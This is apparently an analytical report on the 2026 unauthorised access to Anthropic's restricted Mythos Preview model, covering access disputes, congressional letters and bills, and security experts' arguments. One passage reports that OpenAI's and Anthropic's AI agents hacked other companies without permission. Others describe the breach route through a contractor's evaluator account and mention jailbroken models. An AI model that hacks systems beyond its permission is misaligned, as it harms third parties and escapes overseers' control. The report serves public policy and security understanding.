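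The Fed supervises American banks, but it also runs systems through which they pay one another, and a commercial bank cannot repair a flaw in those systems. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported in June that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would hamper their ability to send money. Warnings about the Fed's systems had helped to draw Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent into the subject. The Fed was not defenceless without Mythos, because it could look for flaws with other tools in the meantime. Still, it is hard to see a plan behind the order in which public bodies got the model, since the OCC was already running its own trial by May.

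Warsh did not say who the deciders were. Anthropic had drawn up the original list, but officials including the national cyber director were negotiating access for civilian agencies. By the end of April, the White House was also trying to influence which private organisations could join.

### The White House opposed a larger programme

Anthropic planned to expand Project Glasswing by about 70 companies and organisations, to roughly 120. On 30 April, nine days after the first report of the breach, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson) quoted an unnamed administration official who said the government had told Anthropic it disagreed with the plan. The Wall Street Journal had reported the dispute first.

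The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected because they feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government.

The shortage of computing power is unrelated to leaks. Anthropic could solve it by obtaining more servers, but until then someone has to decide who gets access first. Federal agencies could also add to the demand. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported on 29 April that White House officials were drafting guidance to let agencies use Mythos, even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

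The White House therefore wanted more users inside government and fewer outside it. Officials may have trusted federal staff more than private companies. But agencies also employ contractors, so the argument about misuse applies to agencies too.

It is also uncertain how much the breach influenced the White House. Lowenkron and Anderson cite it to illustrate the risk but quote no official who gave it as a reason. The Next Web asserts, without naming a source, that the breach had "intensified government anxiety" about adding users. That reaction would be understandable, but the stated objections would have made sense without a breach.

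### Whether the number of users was the weak point

The case for a small group is that each new organisation brings employees and contractors who might share their access or lose control of it. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably already had access through the first 40 companies, and that each addition made a leak more likely.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that have access, but stricter security can offset the increase. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking access in a given year, and that leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak among n organisations is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 40% for 50 organisations and about 70% for 120. If stricter security cut each organisation's risk to 0.4%, the chance for 120 organisations would be about 38%, slightly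 lower than for the original 50.

The breach is better evidence about security than about how many organisations should have access. According to Bloomberg, the group used an outside evaluator's permissions and correctly guessed the model's location. Nobody has reported that a member of Project Glasswing let them in. The group could have used the same route even if the programme had had no members, because Anthropic also uses outside evaluators for unreleased models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* criticised Anthropic for relying on vendor environments instead of technical controls.

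Lindner's point still holds, in a weaker form. One contractor was apparently enough to cause the breach, and the large companies in Project Glasswing have many contractors. A leak through one of them might also have gone unnoticed, since the public learned of this one only after someone talked to a reporter. Still, the breach gives little reason to think that 70 carefully checked newcomers would have been more dangerous than the evaluators who already had accounts. Nagel's proposal also has a gap, because he did not say what security a bank should have to prove before it received the model.

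### Whether restriction still protected anyone

Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* argues that limited releases do not work "if the perimeter isn't actually secure", and that other groups might also have got in. If the restriction was meant to keep every outsider away from the model, it apparently failed on its first day.

Restricting access could still limit how many outsiders had the model. A public release would have given it to any criminal who opened an account, while the breach that Bloomberg reported gave it to a small group whose access Anthropic could in principle cut off. Meanwhile, the members of Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, according to Anthropic. Delaying a public release was therefore useful even though a few outsiders had access, but less useful than that number suggests, because flaws were found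 faster than they were patched.

Organisations without Mythos Preview benefited least from this arrangement. They got their suppliers' patches but could not use the model on their own code, and after 21 April they knew that some outsiders had been able to use it. In his speech, Nagel compared banks that had the model with banks that did not. The breach strengthens the argument for wider access in a way he could not have foreseen, because it raised the possibility that a bank without the model would face an attacker who had it. The Discord group had reportedly attacked nobody, so for European banks this was still only a risk.

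The benefit of restricting access was temporary. In the same June post, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. That favours giving early access to the organisations whose failure would do the most damage, provided they can keep that access secure. By this standard, the Fed should have been among the first to get access for its payment systems.

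### Access by late 2026

In June, Anthropic expanded access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, a larger expansion than the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government beforehand, but did not say whether the White House had withdrawn its objection. The countries included Germany, France, Italy and Spain, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Two days later, Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles securities trades, confirmed that it was getting access, according to Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026).

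On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as having safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for such a release. Later in June, a US export-control order forced the company to briefly withdraw Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

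The two-tier arrangement has lasted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, says Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos through a verification programme. On 30 November Anthropic extended Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector, through an Amazon cloud service for government work, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). A bank that wants to search its own code no longer needs one of 50 places, but it still needs Anthropic's approval to use the model without Fable's safeguards.

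Public bodies outside the United States have had less consistent access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 only in September, three months after selected partners, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) notes that Brussels had been negotiating for access. By September, Anthropic had given vetted partners the next version, Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Britain's AISI, which had tested Mythos Preview in the spring, reportedly did not get to examine Mythos 5.1 before its release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests.

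## US lawmakers asked for a federal framework

Members of Congress said little in public about the breach in the ten days after Bloomberg's report. Their fullest response came on 13 May, three weeks after the report, when 35 members of the House of Representatives sent seven requests to the White House. They wanted a voluntary framework for giving defenders access to models like Mythos Preview. Six months before Anthropic announced the model, two senators had proposed stricter rules in a bill that would make testing compulsory.

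### Few members commented on the breach in April

Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, was one of the first to respond. According to a market-news summary, *Mythos Breach Shows Need for AI Framework, Magaziner*, he said Anthropic was acting responsibly by warning about the risk and working with the Pentagon, but that Congress still needed a federal AI framework. The summary gives no detail about what the framework should contain. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so relations between them were worse than his remark implies.

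Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, also discussed the breach, along with the Federal Reserve and the ceasefire with Iran. A summary of his remarks, *Senator Cramer on Mythos AI, Kevin Warsh, Iran Ceasefire*, gives his topics but not his argument, so it doesn't show that he wanted new rules.

Few other members seem to have spoken publicly about the breach before the end of April, though several spoke about advanced models. On 23 April, two days after Bloomberg's report, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) quotes a committee aide who described the briefings as "proactive engagement" on the new models and what they meant for critical infrastructure. The aide also mentioned a White House memo accusing China of copying American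 models, but neither the aide nor the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, mentioned the breach in their comments to Axios.

Two Republicans on the committee sounded more alarmed that week, but they were talking about jailbroken models, not Mythos Preview. These are models that someone has manipulated into ignoring their safety rules, and they could help a user plan a bombing or a school shooting. Just after a separate briefing on them, August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary", and Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind".

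Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Chrissy Houlahan, wanted the military to have more access to Anthropic's technology. At around the same time, they wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether the Pentagon had considered the harm to security from its dispute with the company. In an announcement from Whitesides' office, *Reps. Whitesides, Houlahan Demand Pentagon Explain Cybersecurity Capability Gap*, he said of American cybersecurity tools, "We're blocking our own military from using them". The announcement discusses the model at length but doesn't mention the breach.

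Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, had already questioned Anthropic's security in a letter to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 2 April, 19 days before Bloomberg's report. Some of the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had just leaked for the second time. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* reports that he also asked why Anthropic had rolled back some internal safety protocols, and that he feared attackers would use the upcoming Mythos model. Anthropic replied that the leak was a packaging mistake caused by human error, "not a security breach", and that it had exposed no customer data. The leak was unrelated to the Discord group, but it gave lawmakers an earlier reason to doubt how carefully the company guarded its products.

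Early reactions to the announcement of Mythos Preview were warmer. On 7 April Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, applauded the companies in Project Glasswing for sharing information and computing capacity (Office of Senator Mark R. Warner, *Warner Statement on Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026).

On 21 April, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked how he would update the Fed's risk assessments for models like Mythos "if used in the wrong hands". According to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026), Warsh answered that the technology was changing ever faster and that the Fed had to get ahead of the risks. He named no specific measure. The hearing was probably over when Bloomberg published its report at 5:41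 pm Washington time that day, and FedScoop's account of the exchange does not mention unauthorised users.

### The letter of 13 May

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the House letter. They addressed it to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* had described him as leading the administration's response to security threats from such models.

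Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025), who are from opposite parties, had sent Cairncross a similar warning in December 2025. They wrote to him about Anthropic's report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used the company's AI against 30 organisations.

The House members began with the backlog of unpatched flaws and doubted that the people who fix software could keep up. The letter, published by the Office of Representative Latta (2026), makes seven requests of Cairncross:

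1. Plan how agencies and software makers will check, rank and respond to a flood of reports about new flaws, including what to tell customers when no patch exists.
2. Identify the programs on which many other systems depend, without publishing a "target map for adversaries".
3. Help operators of critical infrastructure install and test patches, and encourage AI developers to give the maintainers of widely used software early access at little or no cost.
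4. Decide which findings to publish, which to share only with affected companies or vetted defenders, and which to keep within government channels.
5. Set up a voluntary framework under which AI developers offer early access to vetted defenders.
6. Monitor models for sudden jumps in ability and prepare for emergencies such as the theft of model weights.
7. List the legal obstacles that Congress might need to remove, and say whether the government has enough power to impose a patch when an attack is imminent.

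Most of these would have made sense without the Discord group's breach. The signatories gave the breach only two sentences. They noted that unauthorised users had reportedly got in through a vendor environment, and that this was "not model-weight theft". They concluded that "soon after their capabilities are known, restricted frontier systems become targets". In this case, the group had reportedly started using the model on the day it was announced. The lawmakers then said they expected China to try to copy or steal comparable models.

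Axios' *Scoop* (2026) broke the news of the letter, and the Office of Representative Robert E. Latta issued a press release about it, *Latta, Matsui, and 33 Members Send Letter to National Cyber Director*. Neither mentions the breach. Latta and Matsui evidently saw the letter mainly as a plan for finding and fixing flaws.

The signatories wanted the access framework to spell out "how third-party vendor environments are secured", which was the weak point in the breach, according to Bloomberg's source. But the framework was about vetted defenders, such as the security teams of browser and phone makers. If it covered only defenders, it could miss contractors who evaluate models, like the one whose access the group used.

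The House members also wanted developers to be able to revoke access quickly. This mattered in April, when the group could reportedly still use the model two days after Bloomberg's first report. But a developer has to notice misuse before it can cut anyone off, and the group had reportedly been using Mythos Preview for two weeks when Anthropic said it was investigating. The signatories suggested measures that could help developers detect misuse, including identity checks on customers and abuse monitoring that protects users' privacy.

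The signatories listed "unauthorized access to a restricted frontier model" among the emergencies for which Cairncross should plan, along with the release of an equally capable American model with weak or no safeguards. Such a plan could settle in advance which agency calls the developer and who warns the banks. It would help only if the government learned of the breach, but the signatories did not ask for a rule requiring developers to report one.

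The letter's position on access falls between those of Anthropic and the White House. The lawmakers wanted more defenders to have the model and cited reports that the White House had opposed Anthropic's expansion plan, but they did not say the White House was wrong. They asked for "clear, consistent criteria" for expanding, limiting or delaying access, and wanted Cairncross to consult the Treasury on questions affecting finance. Such criteria would have given banks without the model something firmer to appeal to than Anthropic's judgement.

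The signatories asked for a staff briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45 days, by 27 June. Meanwhile, the administration issued an executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation. It also issued an export-control order that made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models. In August, five Democratic senators wrote that the administration's actions on access had raised "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect", according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). In their view, the administration had not yet provided clear criteria.

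### A live demonstration on the same day

Also on 13 May, Anthropic staff showed members of the House Homeland Security Committee how Mythos finds software flaws and reasons about them. An aide who attended said the demonstration "reinforced the urgency" of getting the best American models to federal agencies, including those that defend civilian networks. According to a second person cited in GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), members also discussed safeguards, keeping advanced chips from China, and the risks to poorly funded services such as water systems.

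CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the members wanted to know whether the government was using Mythos and how the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic affected that use. Neither outlet reports a question about the breach, but someone may have asked one, since the meeting was closed and both accounts rely on a few unnamed people. The attendees' descriptions suggest that three weeks after Bloomberg's report, members were more concerned about agencies lacking the model than about its use by outsiders.

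Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, could not attend the demonstration, and neither could Ogles or Delia Ramirez, the leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee. Ogles planned a hearing on Mythos, and the committee's Democrats asked for a classified briefing.

In June Garbarino described a closed-door demonstration that may have been this one. Mythos, on Anthropic's instructions, used a flaw in a banking system to take money out of accounts, then found and repaired the flaw. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary", he said, according to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026). The target was presumably a test system. Anthropic chose and ran the exercise, so it is weaker evidence of how a real bank, with staff watching for intruders, would fare.

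The subcommittee held its hearing on 4 June. According to Tech Policy Press' transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, the opening remarks described such models as a defensive advantage in the right hands and a weapon in the wrong ones. In *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson (D-MS)*, Thompson (2026) wanted extensive cooperation between government and companies but worried about the Trump administration's handling of the issue.

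A day earlier, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, had separately asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent what his department was doing to protect the financial sector from AI-enabled attacks. Her letter, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), gives Mythos as an example of a model that could "supercharge" attackers' ability to find and exploit flaws.

### The bill that would make testing compulsory

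Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. The bill came too early to be a response to Mythos Preview or the breach, but it was the clearest alternative Congress already had to a voluntary framework.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to test these systems. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed for the tests, which could include the code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

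The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines to include a threat to critical infrastructure, a risk that a foreign adversary will turn the system into a weapon, and behaviour that escapes human control. Testers would attack the system with jailbreaking techniques at least as good as those expected in real use. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

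These tests cover what a model can do and how it behaves. The bill sets no standard for contractors' accounts or vendor environments, so a developer could comply in full and still have the weakness the Discord group reportedly used, unless the department chose to look for it.

It is also unclear whether Project Glasswing would have counted as deployment. The bill defines deploying as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". This probably covers a restricted release to outside companies. But the partners used Mythos Preview over the internet and never held a copy, so a lawyer could argue that the model stayed in Anthropic's custody.

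If the bill did cover Project Glasswing, Anthropic would have had to join the testing programme before giving JPMorgan or Microsoft access. It would not have had to pass a test, because the bill sets no pass mark and does not let the department reject a model from a developer that has cooperated. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, accepts that the bill would give the department no power to regulate developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow.

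The bill's sponsors said it would guarantee "common-sense government oversight" of the most advanced systems, according to a description quoted by PYMNTS. PYMNTS noted that this ran counter to the White House's preference for minimal regulation. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill tracker, still showed that referral as the latest action.

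### Would compulsory rules slow defenders down?

The main argument for the voluntary approach is speed. If a government office had to examine each model before a hospital or bank could use it, software makers would have less time to fix flaws before attackers found them.

The delay under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would depend on what it means to "participate" in the programme. If a developer only had to enrol and hand over documents, the delay might be short. If the department insisted on finishing its tests first, it could last months, because the bill sets no deadline for testing. The bill also provides no new funding, according to the blog post on it, and an office without money for staff is likely to develop a backlog. Lawmakers could fix these problems in the drafting, for example with a time limit on testing or an exemption for defensive work.

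Compulsory testing could create a security risk. The Discord group reportedly gained access with help from someone whose job was to evaluate Anthropic's models, and the bill would require a new group of outside evaluators, who could demand the weights. A government laboratory that does classified work may be better protected than a contractor's office, but a stolen copy of the weights would do far more damage than the breach did.

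There is also some evidence that developers will respond to pressure without a law. Gottheimer wrote to Amodei again in the spring, after learning that non-disclosure agreements stopped Project Glasswing's members from warning other organisations about the flaws they found. He argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able to alert smaller ones that run the same software. By 18 May Anthropic had changed its terms to allow members to share urgent threats with trusted partners, according to the Office of Representative Josh Gottheimer's *RELEASE* (2026). This was an easy concession, since sharing warnings served the programme's purpose and probably had little downside for the company.

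The voluntary approach faces a harder test when concessions could embarrass a company or delay a product, and events later in 2026 helped its critics. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Blumenthal wrote in September that OpenAI had reportedly dictated the terms of an outside audit and given the auditors data from only a single week. Researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts that the agents had left on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal argued that this showed the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). House Democrats made a similar complaint in August, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies. They told Amodei that "you have yet to release the relevant logs", according to the Office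 of Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026).

Those cases involved models acting without permission, not people using a model without permission as in April, but the difficulty for lawmakers was similar. Anthropic's first public statement on the April breach was a reply to Bloomberg, and after that the company decided how much to reveal. A voluntary framework would still leave that decision to the company.

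A voluntary framework also depends on developers choosing to join, and the least careful ones have the most reason to stay out. Anthropic had already restricted access to its model, so a framework based on restricted access would mean a bigger change for a rival that planned to release a similar model to everyone. American law could bind such a rival if it did business in the United States, but it would be hard to enforce against a developer abroad that posted its model's weights online.

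The speed argument is persuasive against making defenders wait for government tests. It is much weaker against compulsory reporting, because a developer can notify an agency of a breach while its customers keep patching. Neither the May letter nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have required developers to report breaches.

### Some signatories later backed binding rules

The letter and the bill differ partly because Cairncross could bring agencies and companies together but would have needed Congress to impose broad new duties on AI developers. The signatories requested a voluntary framework in May, but they also asked him which laws were missing, so they had not committed themselves to voluntary rules permanently.

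By the summer, at least two of the lawmakers who had signed the letter wanted to go further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put his name to the FRONTIER Act, a bill whose text is dated 22 July. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for hearings on it because "we can't run AI safety on the honor system", CFO Dive reported. CFO Dive linked the push to concerns about increasingly autonomous systems, including the incidents involving Anthropic's own models, and not to the April breach.

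The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. Organisations licensed by the government would also assess the biggest developers. Binding rules had support within the industry as well as among its critics. OpenAI said in September that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

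Yet the bill's definitions fit the April breach poorly. A developer's plan would have to explain how it identifies and responds to a "critical safety incident", which includes unauthorised access to model weights. The breach would probably not have qualified, because the Discord group reportedly used the model without accessing its weights and nobody has reported any harm. The definition of deployment also leaves out access given to a third party mainly for developing or evaluating a model. That exception makes sense for testing, since it lets outside experts examine a model before its release, but it also covers the kind of access that the Discord group reportedly exploited.

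## Security specialists disagreed about what the breach proved

In the week after Bloomberg's report of 21 April, security specialists and technology writers discussed the breach itself, which most officials had not addressed. Some argued that if a Discord group could reach Mythos Preview, hostile governments must already have it. Others thought the episode discredited Anthropic, because it showed that either the company's security was careless or its warnings were exaggerated. Many security professionals saw an ordinary failure to control a contractor's access that did not change the model's capabilities. Nearly all relied on the same few facts from Bloomberg's report, so they differed mainly over what those facts implied.

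### From a Discord group to foreign intelligence agencies

David Lindner is the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, which sells application security tools. On 23 April, two days after Bloomberg's report, he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got hold of Mythos Preview, "it's already been breached by China". He cited no sign of Chinese activity. John Gruber made a similar point that day on his technology blog, Daring Fireball, in *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026). He asked why anyone wouldn't assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had access too.

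Their reasoning is somewhat persuasive. An intelligence agency has more money, staff and patience than a group of hobbyists, so it could probably have used any route open to the group. Anyone else with the data from the Mercor breach could have made the same guess about the model's location. The group had reportedly used the model for two weeks before Anthropic said it was investigating, so a quieter intruder might also have escaped notice.

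But this only shows that an agency could have got in. It would have needed the permissions of someone like the group's contractor, and to try during the few weeks when this route was open. Spies do recruit and hack contractors, but nobody has reported that they did so here.

A hypothetical example shows how much the break-in should change an analyst's estimate. Suppose an analyst put the chance that China had the model at 10% before Bloomberg's report, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a break-in by amateurs was three times as likely if China had the model as if it did not, since weak security would make both amateur and Chinese access more likely. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. That is more than double the original estimate but well short of Lindner's certainty. For the estimate to reach 90%, the break-in would have to be 81 times as likely if China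 had the model.

Gruber's question makes more sense as advice on planning. A bank can prepare for an attacker who has Mythos Preview without believing that such an attacker exists. Jeff Brown, a consultant quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), recommended on 24 April that companies rehearse for an adversary with lasting access to a machine that finds zero-day vulnerabilities.

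Lindner's assumption of Chinese access becomes misleading when someone repeats it as a finding. PointGuard AI, which sells security for AI systems, called his remark an "explicit nation-state exposure assessment from a credible CISO" in *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* and listed it among its reasons for treating the incident as more serious. But Lindner had inferred Chinese access from the breach, so treating his opinion as additional evidence counts the breach twice. He was also unsure how much of the model's supposed danger was real and how much was marketing. Chinese access would be much less alarming if the danger was mostly marketing.

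Stefanie Schappert, a journalist at the news site Cybernews, made a more careful argument on 24 April in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026). She asked readers to imagine the consequences if criminals were the next to get in the same way, which does not assume that anyone else already had. Her main concern was the patch window, which she thought Mythos had cut from days to a few hours. She drew on a briefing from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which more than 250 security leaders had helped to write. She mistakenly dated the group's first access to February, when Bloomberg's source put it on 7 April, but her argument does not depend on the date.

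John Gallagher of Viakoo, which secures internet-connected devices, compared not knowing who held the model to the uncontrolled distribution of enriched uranium. In the same comments, published by the trade publication Information Security Buzz on 23 April, he reasoned that there had probably been no significant exposure, because nobody had issued a public warning. The lack of a warning is weak evidence, since a company can only warn people about intruders it has noticed.

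### What has emerged about China since April

In June the claim about China seemed to gain support. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said officials had restricted Anthropic's newest models partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access when it discussed the restrictions with the company.

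A day later, Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, gave a different version of the same suspicion, in which the group had used a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers discovered in Fable 5, Anthropic's public model. That would be misuse of a product anyone outside China could sign up for, rather than unauthorized access to a restricted model, as in April. Neither account connects the suspected group with the Discord channel or Anthropic's contractors.

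Other reports, though, weakly suggest that the Chinese government did not have the model. In April a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic staff for access to Mythos at a closed meeting in Singapore, and the company refused. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarises a New York Times report in which US officials said Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. A government that already had the model would have had less reason to ask. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Chinese officials feared the model could become an offensive weapon and described it as one they "cannot get".

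Neither report rules out secret access. A think tank might not know what an intelligence service had, and a service with stolen access would want to hide it. Anthropic's ban on use from China has also not kept everyone out. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that users there included military researchers, though the headline refers to Claude in general and doesn't mention Mythos.

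The published evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes Lindner's claim. Anthropic's records would be the best way to test it. But to rule out a foreign state, the company would have to show that the person behind each session was the account holder, which is hard if a contractor has shared a login.

### Gruber's dilemma

Gruber was at least as interested in Anthropic as in China. His post argues that the company comes out badly whatever the truth about its model:

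1. Mythos Preview is either as dangerous as Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, claim, or it is not.
2. If it is that dangerous, letting a Discord group use it was "a colossal screw up".
3. If the breach is "no big deal", Anthropic and Amodei were not being honest about the danger.
4. Either way, the company looks like "a total clown show".

The third step of the argument does not follow from the second. The second is about how dangerous the model is, while the third is about how much the breach mattered, and a dangerous model can be breached without harm. If a laboratory leaves a freezer of deadly virus samples unlocked and visitors only look inside, nobody falls ill, but the virus is still deadly. Mythos Preview may have been a dangerous model that Anthropic guarded poorly and whose unauthorized users happened to build simple websites.

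This possibility answers Gruber's accusation that Anthropic was dishonest, but not his criticism of its security. The more dangerous the model was, the worse it was to lose control of it, and the company can take no credit for what the intruders chose to do. Gruber's argument is therefore much stronger against Anthropic's security than against its honesty. He also pointed to the earlier leak of Claude Code's source code.

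In a June post on the blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick placed Anthropic's claims somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution (Masnick and Gellis, 2026, *mythos*). People in the industry had told him that the tool was good and useful but "not magical". That month, a US official said Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during a test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). If the official is right, the danger was at least partly real, though one finding does not establish everything Anthropic claimed.

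Jake Williams, another IANS consultant, attacked Anthropic's claims without making Gruber's mistake, by looking at how the company had behaved. If Mythos were as dangerous as the marketing implied, he said, it would be "wildly irresponsible" not to have first-rate systems for spotting unusual use. To him, the missed intrusion suggested that Anthropic was holding the model back mainly because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone.

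Williams had a fair point about monitoring. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik noted that Anthropic could "log and track model use", according to AIChief, which summarised an article from The Verge. That article, *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026), found no good excuse for the lapse. But companies often fail to protect things they value. Aaron Turner, also of IANS, listed several earlier lapses, including Anthropic's release of MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, without a way to check who was connecting. If Anthropic was careless with its products in general, as Turner thought, its carelessness with Mythos is weak evidence of whether it believed its own warnings. Even if Williams was right about what the company believed, the model could still be dangerous.

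Commentators also disagreed about whether Anthropic had missed the group. Agnidipta Sarkar of the security firm ColorTokens told Information Security Buzz the good news was that Anthropic had detected and contained the breach. Anthropic's first statement supports Williams more than Sarkar, since the company said only that it was investigating a report, but staff may have noticed something earlier.

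### Altman's charge came before the news of the breach

Sam Altman, the chief executive of rival company OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on the podcast Core Memory before Bloomberg reported the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted him. He was criticising how Anthropic had promoted the model, though Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted the phrase in his article about the breach. The episode, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), is dated 21 April, the day of Bloomberg's report. A TechCrunch story about the remark, reposted as PoweredByAI's *Sam Altman throws shade at Anthropic’s cyber model, Mythos* (2026), has a timestamp equivalent to 20:37 UTC, about an hour before Bloomberg published.

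Altman had an obvious interest in making a competitor's product seem less impressive. He could still be right that Anthropic benefited from frightening people, but a company can profit from a true warning, so tests are needed to determine how dangerous the model was.

However, the publicity may have encouraged the breach. Tim Mackey of Black Duck, which sells tools for checking software, told Information Security Buzz that Anthropic's message had worked as a challenge. He compared it to a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which hackers win by proving that they got in. Members of a Discord channel devoted to unreleased models were an obvious audience for such a challenge.

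### An ordinary way in

Brown of IANS found the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness" and called it "supply chain 101 wearing an AI costume". He meant that the weakness lay with an outside supplier, as it often does. The group needed no new technique for attacking AI.

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a state government body that shares information about threats with other public bodies in California, took a similar view in *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin of 28 April, a week after Bloomberg's report. Citing unnamed open sources, the centre wrote that three people had gained unauthorised access, where Bloomberg had written of "a handful". It also relayed Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about who could reach the model.

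The centre concluded that the reports did "not change the core assessment" of what Mythos could do, but that vendor portals and test environments were now "part of the risk picture". Both points are reasonable, since the centre had learned something about Anthropic's contractors but nothing new about the model. A stolen login does not make a model better at finding flaws, but it does let more people use that ability. The core assessment was not independent, however, because the centre took its account of the model largely from Anthropic and from security firms, including Palo Alto Networks, a partner in Project Glasswing.

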